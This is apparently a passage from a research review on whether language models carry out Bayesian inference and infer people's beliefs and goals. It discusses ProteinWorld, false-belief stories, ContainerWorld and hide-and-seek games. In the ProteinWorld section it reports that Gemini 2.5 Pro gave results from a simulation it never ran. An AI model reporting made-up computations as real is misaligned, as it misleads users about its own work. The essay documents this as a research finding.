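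Chlon and colleagues also trained a probe that recovered the number of heads and tosses almost perfectly from the models' activations. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another, the forecast moved most of the way to the first prompt's forecast, while copying random parts had almost no effect. So the model uses something like these counts, which are the sufficient statistic for coin tosses. This is about as close as any experiment on a general-purpose model has come to meeting the second standard for implementing Bayesian inference, though only for coins.

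### Consistency and accuracy

A model can follow Bayes' rule and still reach wrong conclusions if its likelihoods are wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' updates with those that Bayes' rule implies given the models' own stated beliefs. Some ways of asking for an update gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to draw on a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the same beliefs. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are inaccurate.

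The corridor example shows how this can happen. Suppose people there often wander (β = 0.25), so the correct posterior for coffee after one left turn is 0.41. A model that assumes a β of 3 and applies Bayes' rule perfectly will answer 0.99. A model that makes the same assumption but answers 0.5 is inconsistent with that assumption, yet much closer to the correct posterior.

### Twenty questions and invented proteins

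In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues published the most thorough test of general-purpose models so far. It covers coherence, distance from the exact posterior and the practical consequences of the errors, with and without written reasoning.

One study tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B gave coherent probabilities in 30 scenarios built from forecasting questions. Ten scenarios covered an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. Another ten described the same event in two wordings, which should get the same probability. The last ten used a series of six increasingly strict thresholds, for which the probability should never rise. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations more than half the time. For example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by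 a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma.

Both results need careful interpretation. The models' answers were partly random, and any discrepancy, however small, counted as a violation. A model whose answers varied between 50% and 60% would often fail even if its average answers were perfectly coherent. Within one chat, however, a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can subtract it from 100% to get 65% for the opposite. Filbry and his co-authors conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs across conversations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can act on beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution, so incoherent answers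 may still be sincere in a practical sense.

The researchers tested updating with two games. In 20 Questions, the model must identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. It lists its own candidates, adds more as it goes, and after each answer rates how well every candidate fits all the answers so far. The researchers scale these ratings into a posterior. To check whether the ratings are consistent with the model's own probabilities, they also ask it, separately for each question, how likely the answer would be for each animal, and multiply those probabilities together. If the model gives a sea otter a 0.9 chance of the first answer and a 0.5 chance of the next, the otter's weight should be 0.45.

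The other game, ProteinWorld, has an objectively correct answer. A program generates eight fictional proteins with eight measurable attributes and six possible experiments. The names are invented so that nothing in the training data can help. The prompt lists the proteins, their prior probabilities and the exact distribution of every attribute. In the simple version, each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. The model picks up to six experiments and states a posterior after each.

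In a smaller example, four proteins were equally likely before an experiment measured an attribute at −1.47. For the protein Xylocorein, the attribute has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, so the probability density at −1.47 is 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance 0.81, so the density is 0.012. The measurement practically rules out the other two proteins. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first and ruled out the other two proteins, but it gave Nebulase a probability of 0.357 instead of 0.033.

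Filbry and colleagues compared each model with two ideal observers. One saw the same experimental results as the model and provided the correct posterior at every step. The other also chose its own experiments, which showed how much the model's errors lowered its performance over a whole game. Without reasoning, all five models tested departed widely from the correct posterior after a few experiments. By the end of both games, the observer that chose its own experiments gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points more probability than any model did. The older models, Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-4, hardly did better than chance on the proteins.

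The tasks were very different, which may explain why this seems inconsistent with the tiny losses that Chlon and colleagues measured. Predicting the next toss only requires a running count, and they read the forecast directly from the model's token probabilities. In ProteinWorld, a model without reasoning has to evaluate several normal densities, multiply and normalise them, and write down the result at once. How researchers read a belief also matters. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs decoded from inside a model followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs it stated, at least in the early rounds. Updating got worse as the games went on.

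### With reasoning and code

Three of the five models could reason in writing before they answered. With reasoning on, they came very close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had run. Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the ideal observer that chose its own experiments. In the four-protein example, it wrote out the formula for the normal density, worked through each protein and arrived at 0.967. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from a model running out of space before it finished. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models, and Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

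The hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior. The attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways and the experiments are noisy, so the likelihood of a result is an average over every possible combination of attributes. The practical solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and averages how well they explain the results. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version, and its answers for one world with four proteins were typical.

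| Protein | Ideal observer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then reported results from one it had never run. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it reasoned about which proteins could plausibly have produced the results. This approach was sensible, but Gemini treated average values as certain and ruled out two proteins whose combined probability should have been 0.42. This answer scored far worse on KL divergence than the made-up simulation (about 7 bits against 1.5) because the measure heavily penalises giving zero probability to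 something that is still possible.

When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. The small differences in the last column are about as large as random sampling would produce. Over whole games, it matched the ideal observer. Filbry and colleagues also report that reasoning models did as well at 20 Questions on their own as when an external program did the updating for them.

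### What ProteinWorld supplies

The prompt in ProteinWorld contains everything needed to apply Bayes' rule, so the model only has to do the calculation. For the stranger in the corridor, the equivalent would be telling the observer that she wants either tea or coffee, that the odds are seven to three, and that a coffee drinker turns left 88% of the time. Someone watching a real person has to supply the list of goals and the likelihoods before calculating anything.

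20 Questions is closer to that situation, because the model proposes the candidates and judges how each would answer. It can also add an animal halfway through, as an observer may suddenly realise that the stranger is pacing during a phone call. But the likelihoods are still easy to judge, because whether a sea otter swims is a matter of fact. How often a thirsty person takes the long way round depends on the person and the building. Since the researchers took the likelihoods from the model itself, good consistency in this game doesn't show that those likelihoods were right.

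Several studies suggest that reasoning helps less when the model has to supply the assumptions. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as how common a disease is, with a range of uncertainty, which is in effect asking for a prior. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning brought no consistent benefit. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models were given prompts with varying amounts of background information and had to choose experiments. They gave new data too much weight, and the first result seems to have overridden most of their prior. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning improved inference from evidence more than it improved the choice of which evidence to collect.

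Poker comes closer to reading a person, because a player's bets depend on a hand that the opponent can't see. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) compared 1,084 of Llama 3.1 70B's stated beliefs about an opponent's hand with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also took the opponent's bets into account. The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only posterior, so it made too little use of the bets. The difference was small, and the result comes from one older model without a reasoning mode. Still, the failure concerns working out how likely each action would be given what the other person knows or wants, which is the step that ProteinWorld leaves out.

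### Does working it out in writing count?

A model that writes out Bayes' rule or runs a simulation is doing in-context learning under Lampinen and colleagues' broad definition, because it uses its input to adapt to the case at hand without changing its weights. Each step it writes becomes input for later steps, so the model is in a sense giving itself more context.

The log-loss argument predicts a different kind of inference, in which a network's forecast of the next token already reflects the posterior without anyone mentioning probability. A model that writes out the normal density is applying a textbook formula, much as a statistician would with pen and paper. The statistician's worked answer would not be evidence that her snap judgements of people are Bayesian. When the model writes code, it turns the problem into a correct program and Python does the arithmetic.

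This hardly matters for whether a model *can* infer someone's goal by Bayes' rule. Turning a situation into hypotheses and likelihoods is harder than multiplying the numbers, and a model that did it well would deserve credit for the inference even if something else did the multiplication. Written reasoning also makes the posterior easier to examine. Instead of training a probe, a researcher could change 0.967 to 0.5 in the model's notes and see whether its next choice of experiment changed accordingly. Filbry and colleagues didn't try this, so a model may still reach its answer partly through steps other than those it writes down.

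The distinction matters a great deal for what a model does by default. In ProteinWorld, the model is explicitly asked for a probability distribution. A user who complains about a late delivery doesn't ask for one, and nothing in the complaint indicates a hidden goal to infer. If the model replies at once, it has to make any inference about what the user wants without writing out its reasoning first, which worked well for coin tosses and badly for proteins.

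## What theory-of-mind tests require of a model

Unlike problems about coin tosses or invented proteins, which have exact answers, theory-of-mind tests involve people's goals. But they rarely specify a prior or a likelihood, so nobody can calculate the correct posterior. Older tests come from psychology and ask questions about a short story, while newer ones put the model in a game or a simulated building. Each kind tests a different part of the Bayesian calculation.

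| Test | What the model has to work out | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief story | Where a character thinks an object is | Forward model, from what she saw to what she does |
| Hint | What a speaker wants | Posterior over goals |
| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew a remark would hurt | Posterior over beliefs |
| Repeated game | An opponent's next move and the best reply | Posterior predictive and its use |
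| Coordination without communication | What a partner will choose, given what the partner knows | Forward model |
| Changing beliefs by acting | Which events will leave someone with a certain belief | Forward model, used for planning |

### One story, step by step

The Sally-Anne test uses a false-belief story. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models many stories of this type. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home without knowing this, and the model must predict where he will look for the cat.

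| Event | Where the cat is | Where John thinks it is | Where Mark thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| John puts the cat in the basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| John leaves | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Mark moves the cat to the box | Box | Basket | Box |
| Mark leaves and John returns | Box | Basket | Box |

The only right answer is the basket, which a reader can find by tracking what each person last saw. John saw the cat go into the basket and saw nothing after that, so any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion about his belief. The question gives his goal, which is to find the cat. With that goal and only two containers, the softmax formula makes the basket his more likely choice for every β above zero. In the corridor, by contrast, changing β alone could reverse the observer's conclusion.

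The standard stories leave no uncertainty about what a character saw. Adding some would turn this story into a test of Bayesian inference. For example, the story could give a 30% chance that John was watching through a window when Mark moved the cat out of the basket. If John always looks where he thinks the cat is, the model should give a 0.7 probability that he looks in the basket. Raising the chance that he saw the move to 60% should lower that probability to 0.4.

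### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Kosinski's final set had 40 tasks, each combining a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 questions about the eight stories correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children did in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

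The first version of the study, from February 2023, lacked the true-belief stories, and critics soon showed why they mattered. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that the character had no reason to be wrong. In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave chocolate a probability of 95%. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box.

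These answers suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually end. Ullman argued that a few failures like this should outweigh many successes, because a general ability would survive such small changes. Kosinski replied that the altered scenarios came from only two of the 40 tasks (quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025), but he also added similar controls to every task. GPT-4 handled the popcorn story well. When Sam looked inside the bag before reading the label, 88.5% of the model's completions described her as believing it held popcorn. When a cousin had told her the truth, 99.6% did.

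*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with 1,907 people. All three models and the people scored almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models again did badly. People also failed half of these, so the alterations were harder than Ullman had assumed, but people still did significantly better than the models.

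GPT-4 also reached adult level on stories about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*). Nesting requires a model to track more about who knows what, but it doesn't by itself introduce uncertain evidence.

### Stories with uncertain evidence

Some of Strachan and colleagues' other tests come closer to requiring Bayesian inference. In the hinting test, a model must infer a desire from a remark. For example, if a friend near a closed window mentions the heat, they probably want someone to open it. GPT-4 did better than people on this test. But many hints have a conventional meaning, so a model could learn to match the remark to the request without considering what else the speaker might want.

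The faux pas test depends more on evidence. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and Jill has just bought them. The model must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Only "no" counts as correct, and GPT-4 lost marks by answering that the story didn't make this clear. A Bayesian could defend that answer, since Lisa probably didn't know but might have. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

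Llama 2 had beaten people on the original faux pas test, where the speaker never knows the fact that makes her remark hurtful. To find out whether the models were using the evidence, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that she didn't, or gave no indication either way. GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction. It was unsure in 42 of 90 answers about the neutral versions, compared with 17 when the remark implied knowledge and 6 when it implied ignorance. Llama 2 didn't clearly distinguish the neutral versions from those implying knowledge. Either its prior for ignorance was too strong for this evidence to overcome, or it wasn't weighing the evidence.

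This is good evidence that GPT-4 used what the speaker said to infer what she knew. It shows only the direction of the update, though, because the researchers coded each answer as "knew", "didn't know" or "unsure" and had no exact posterior for comparison.

### What a score can hide

Hu and colleagues describe several ways a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A prior about forks would then produce the answer without any inference about Anne. Companies can also update a model on examples it is known to fail, so a better score on those examples doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a better method. The classic stories are now so widely available that a perfect score on them from a 2026 model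 would be very weak evidence of theory of mind.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. In the transparent-bag story, it might not infer that the popcorn is visible through the bag. A story's wording can also mislead, since a reader told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag may take this as a hint that she has to rely on the label. Hu and her co-authors recommend controls for these extra demands and comparisons with actual human scores. They also favour tests of the parts of inverse planning, such as whether a model expects people to choose efficient routes and to trade costs against rewards. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, similarly ask for tests that rule out learned associations, as researchers do when testing animals.

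In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, their term for the ability to predict what others will do. They think researchers should measure functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to others' behaviour. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who makes a good prediction will act on it, but Riemer and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for some language models.

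In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. When asked to predict the opponent's move, Llama 2 70B was right 96.8% of the time. When asked to play, it averaged about 0.03 points a round, close to the zero expected from random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have averaged 0.95. In Bayesian terms, the model had a nearly perfect posterior predictive but made almost no use of it when choosing moves. A simple count of past moves would predict this opponent just as well, so the model's accuracy doesn't show whether it inferred the opponent's goals.

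SimpleToM, a 2024 test by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, checks for a similar gap within stories by comparing a model's answers about what a character is aware of with its predictions of what the character will do. Models often answer the awareness questions correctly but predict the wrong action, which suggests that the link from belief to action in their forward model is weak.

Riemer and colleagues would credit a model with theory of mind if it adapts well, whatever its method. Hu and colleagues ask whether the model's computation resembles the human one. Both demands are reasonable for the Bayesian question, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A model could respond perfectly to an opponent by learning which of its own moves earn points, without predicting the opponent at all. The consistency test that Muchovej and colleagues ran on GPT-4o is closer to Hu and colleagues'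 standard.

### Acting on beliefs

Results from newer models have weakened the claim that language models can answer questions about other minds but can't act on the answers. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turned the false-belief story into a planning problem. The model had to give characters certain beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that a marble is in the basket, the model could put the marble there while she watches, send her out and then move it.

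Each task also had a version that asked questions about a finished story with the same beliefs. On 440 tasks involving false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions but only 34% of the planning versions. GPT-5 passed 77% and 80%, respectively. It succeeded at planning on 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, so for GPT-5 the questions weren't simply an easier version of the same test. Across all 600 tasks, GPT-5 was the only model to outperform human participants, although its results varied more with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base.

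The characters always did as they were told and believed what they had seen, so GPT-5 never had to infer a belief or a goal from their behaviour. Its success therefore shows that it can plan with a forward model, at least when that model is simple.

Models do much worse when several of them must coordinate. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed them in a simulated house where each had private information and could send few messages. The researchers kept a task only after checking that agents could complete it when they all had the same information. On the hard set, none of seven models completed any task on all three of its attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3% of individual attempts but correctly answered 44% of questions about what its partners knew.

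That looks like the gap Riemer and colleagues described, but the results on the standard set are different. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures there, and Gemini Pro did better at the tasks (39%) than at the questions (27.5%). The researchers also generated the hard set mainly from examples that current models had failed, so the very low scores on it partly result from that selection. Still, most of the failures they examined involved poor use of information, such as withholding a fact a partner needed.

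### Games against opponents and with partners

A repeated game gives a model evidence about another player, so the game can test whether the model updates its beliefs about that player as well as how it acts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two such games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the first, the player being tested was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and predicted how the employee would react to the program's choices.

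Over 150 rounds, people averaged 0.545 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, which isn't a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371, but 0.556 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Putting the prediction into the context evidently helped GPT-4.1 act on it, which suggests that the gap in rock-paper-scissors was partly due to prompting. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's score also rose by more than half with this prompt, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so a higher score is weak evidence of better inference.

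The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about the other player. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did worse. The comparison somewhat favoured GPT-5 because it could see a record of the last ten rounds, but people had to remember them.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted a model of a player who assigns a probability to each possible opponent level and updates it every round. By the end of a game, the fitted probability of the correct level was higher for GPT-5 than for people. This resembles a Bayesian posterior, but the researchers inferred it from GPT-5's moves, without access to the network's internals. A simpler model explained those moves better after they adjusted for model complexity. Players with more accurate fitted beliefs also did not earn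 significantly more. The results show that GPT-5 adapts very well to an opponent, but not whether it keeps anything like these probabilities.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, removed the evidence from behaviour altogether. Two copies of a model had to choose the same word from a list without communicating. A choice that people can converge on in this way is called a Schelling point. In one example, one copy plays a tailor, the other plays a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know:

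- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel".
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", the only word unconnected with either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the 14 models made it only about 20% to 30% of the time in the second, usually because the tailor didn't account for the surgeon's ignorance. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in the third unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

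Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it find the intended associations, and there is no human baseline. But unlike a familiar story, the game requires a model to change its forecast of the same partner when only the partner's knowledge changes. This makes it a useful test of the forward model, but it can't test how a model updates on behaviour because neither player sees the other act.

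### How a network keeps track of beliefs

Hu and colleagues cite work by Jamali and colleagues (2023), who found that language models' activations contain information about whether a character's belief is true or false. Like any probing result, this finding doesn't by itself show that a model uses the information to answer.

Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* by altering a network's activations. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other seeing. They found that the network gives each character, object and state a kind of label based on its order of appearance, and stores the labels together. When a question asks what a character believes about an object, the network uses the matching labels to find the right state and then retrieves the word for it. They call each such retrieval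 a lookback. If the story specifies that one character can see the other, another lookback adds what the observer saw to the observer's beliefs.

This is much like the binding operation in the wind-tunnel experiments. It is a sensible way to solve a story with a single right answer, and it doesn't require graded probabilities. GPT-4's 88.5% for popcorn doesn't show that it uses them either, because it is the share of completions that gave that answer, and the variation could come from how the model read the story. If John had a 30% chance of seeing Mark move the cat, the network would have to combine the basket and the box in the right proportions, which a lookback that retrieves only one location can't do.

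## Predicting actions, inferring minds and using the result

Muchovej and colleagues designed their test of GPT-4o around the third standard for implementing Bayesian inference, which is that a model predicts people's behaviour and explains it in the same way. A story with one right answer can't test this, so they needed a world small enough that they could ask about every possible state of mind in it.

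In ContainerWorld, a man stands in the corner of a room. A closed box is within his reach, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs about what each container holds, which may be wrong, and he likes apples, oranges or both. There are nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires, which makes 243 cases. For each case, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would go to and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". These probabilities make up GPT-4o's forward model.

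MovieWorld has the same structure. A man at a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, but not both, because each lasts two hours. Each is an action film, a romance or an action romance, and he has beliefs about the genre of each.

### How GPT-4o expected people to act

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with a simple human-like rule. Under this rule, the man takes the nearer option unless he believes that the nearer one offers only what he dislikes and the farther one offers something he likes. They report that GPT-4o's predictions matched the rule in 87% of cases in ContainerWorld and 60% in MovieWorld.

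The baseline for these figures is 85%, because a model that always chose the nearer or earlier option would agree with the rule that often in either world. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o sent the man to the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where the rule does, and in 29 of the other 207. In MovieWorld it chose the later film in all 36 such cases, but also in 97 of the others. So it took beliefs and desires into account in both worlds, but it was much more likely to choose a 90-minute wait than a walk across the room.

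Some of those 97 predictions may be reasonable, because the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. A man who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but a man who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance, so he has a reason to wait for a pure action film. This could explain at most 18 of the 97 cases, or 36 if someone who likes both genres would wait for a film that combines them.

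The wording of the questions may have mattered too. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter report of the work, includes the prompts. The first question is which container John "would" take fruit from, and the second is which screening Alex "should" go to. The second is a request for advice, and good advice could depend on what the films really are, which the prompt also stated.

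### Running the predictions backwards

The researchers then used Bayes' rule to invert this forward model and compared the resulting posteriors with GPT-4o's direct answers about what the man believed, what he liked, or both.

Suppose the man thinks the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that the forward model gives this walk a probability of 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.2 if he likes both fruits and 0.05 if he likes only oranges. If the three desires are equally likely beforehand, the posterior is 0.78 for apples only, 0.17 for both and 0.04 for oranges only. A consistent model should give roughly those figures when asked what he likes.

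In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's direct answers did not correlate positively with the posteriors calculated from its own predictions. The table gives the correlations for MovieWorld, along with two other tests. One checks whether answers in one world predict the corresponding answers in the other. The other test, in the last two columns, is more lenient. It only requires that the inferred state of mind, when put back into the forward model, produces the action it was meant to explain.

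| GPT-4o's answer | Correlation between the two worlds | Correlation with the calculated posterior, MovieWorld | Explains the action, ContainerWorld | Explains the action, MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Belief | 0.78 | 0.03 | 78% | 81% |
| Desire | 0.18 | 0.57 | 58% | 83% |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 | 0.13 | 56% | 89% |

Desires, which are the closest of these to intentions, transferred worst from one world to the other. Beliefs transferred well, but in MovieWorld they were almost unrelated to the posteriors calculated from GPT-4o's predictions.

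A weakness of the comparison with Bayes' rule is that it assumes a prior GPT-4o may not share. In the formulas that Muchovej, Lee and colleagues published, the prior term doesn't vary with the desire, so all three desires count as equally likely. Nobody asked GPT-4o for its own prior. If it had assumed that 80% of people like both fruits, 10% like only apples and 10% like only the other fruit, the posterior in the example would be 0.63 for liking both and 0.35 for apples only. GPT-4o could then have given the "wrong" answer while following Bayes' rule perfectly. But the man's action would still shift the answer in the right direction, so a different prior would normally weaken the correlation without removing it, and is unlikely to explain correlations near zero.

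The lenient check doesn't need a prior, but its scores are easy to misread. A model that ignored the action would pass half the time, because the researchers tested both actions in every situation. A perfect score may also be impossible. Under the human-like rule, a man who thinks the box holds both fruits never walks to the basket, so no desire can explain it if he does. A model that followed the rule exactly could score at most 72% on desires and 83% on beliefs. GPT-4o's forward model differed from the rule, so its limits would have been somewhat different, but its 78% on beliefs in ContainerWorld was probably close to the maximum. Its 58% on desires was not much better than it would have scored by ignoring the action. When it had to infer beliefs and desires together, some combination could nearly always explain the action, but it found one in only 10 of 18 cases.

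### Newer models

For these results, the researchers tested only one model, in November 2024, and it answered without reasoning in writing first. They expected other models to perform similarly. Their method requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which ruled out Claude 3.5 at the time.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests later models on two parts of the same problem, inferring what a character is aware of and predicting what the character will do. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the crisps are mouldy. GPT-5 correctly answered over 95% of the questions about awareness, but its accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower when it had to predict behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the best at predicting behaviour, at 84%.

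More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning on theory-of-mind questions was associated with failures, and that limiting its length improved the results. The form of the reasoning may matter more. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trained models to write short if-then rules connecting what a character sees, believes and does. This raised average accuracy by 7.2% over the same kind of training with free-form reasoning. But none of these studies compared a model's predictions with its explanations of the same behaviour, so it is unknown whether a current reasoning model would pass the test that GPT-4o failed.

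### Hide-and-seek against a known mind

A model might infer something correctly and then fail to act on it, or act well without having inferred it. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places to separate these possibilities. Both players choose at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

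The opponents are programs that learn during the game. The simplest estimates how often the other player chooses each place. The second assumes that the other player learns this way and tries to anticipate its choices, and the third allows for the other player being either of the first two kinds. In every round, the simulator provides the exact values of the opponent's belief, which is the probability it assigns to the other player choosing the first place, and the probability that the opponent will choose the first place itself.

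To play well, the language model has to predict the opponent's next choice from past rounds and then work out the best response, which is to match the likelier choice as seeker and avoid it as hider. The model's move and the opponent's move together determine the payoff.

Payoff alone is weak evidence of how well a player predicts actions or infers beliefs. If the opponent will choose the first place with probability 0.9, a seeker that forecasts 0.51 makes the same move as one that forecasts 0.9. A player could also do well by picking up a simple pattern, without inferring what the opponent believes. Each player knows the other's goal from the rules, so the hidden quantity is a belief, and the game doesn't test whether a model can infer an unknown goal.

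The researchers therefore tested GPT-5.4 on recorded matches of ten rounds, giving it different information each time.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's exact update rules, the latest moves and GPT-5.4's own previous calculation | 6 matches, 54 points | Forecast within 0.001 of the true probability on 96.3% of points |
| The history alone | 24 matches, 216 points | Average squared error on the opponent's belief of 0.027, against 0.013 for a constant guess |
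| The history and its own estimate of the opponent's belief | 6 matches, 54 decisions | Chose the best action 66.7% of the time |
| The history and the opponent's true belief | The same 54 decisions | Chose the best action 96.3% of the time |

The first row resembles the tests in which a prompt supplies the likelihood and the model only has to calculate. GPT-5.4 carried out the opponent's updates almost perfectly, and the two missing points came from one match in which it stopped giving valid answers. (The other 96.3% in the table is a separate result that also happens to be 52 out of 54.)

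The second row shows that GPT-5.4 estimated the opponents' beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of 50%. The squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 11 for the constant guess, which was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs rarely strayed far from 50%. GPT-5.4's reports could still have contained useful information. For example, if an opponent's true belief is 0.6, a report of 0.75 is on the correct side of 0.5 but has a squared error of 0.0225, compared with 0.01 for the constant guess.

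The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the true belief, its own estimate or a belief from another match, and measured its regret, the expected points it gave up by not choosing the best action. With the true belief, its regret was 0.19 points per decision lower than with its own estimate and 0.30 lower than with a belief from another match. Its own estimates were evidently better than beliefs from the wrong match. The comparison also shows that GPT-5.4 used the content of the true belief, since merely having a number in the prompt didn't help.

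### Training a smaller model to forecast

In a second set of experiments, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, to choose good moves. Before this training, it lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker and 14.4 as hider against the most sophisticated of the training opponents. Afterwards, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. A related version, trained to fill in the opponent's strategy and next move before its own, also played better. But on six recorded matches, the squared error of its forecasts was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess. Its reports of the opponent's belief were also worse than a constant guess.

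Xie, Zhao and Wilson then trained the model directly on the opponent's true action probabilities. The prompt included a specification of the opponent's type and settings, but not its current state or update rules. On 60 new matches, the squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess.

The model lost most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the specification and it had to infer what kind of opponent it faced. They then trained two copies of the model further, for the same number of steps. The specification appeared in every example for one copy and in half the examples for the other. The table shows the squared errors on another 60 matches.

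| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | With the specification | History alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Extra training, always with the specification | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Extra training, with the specification half the time | 0.009 | 0.034 |

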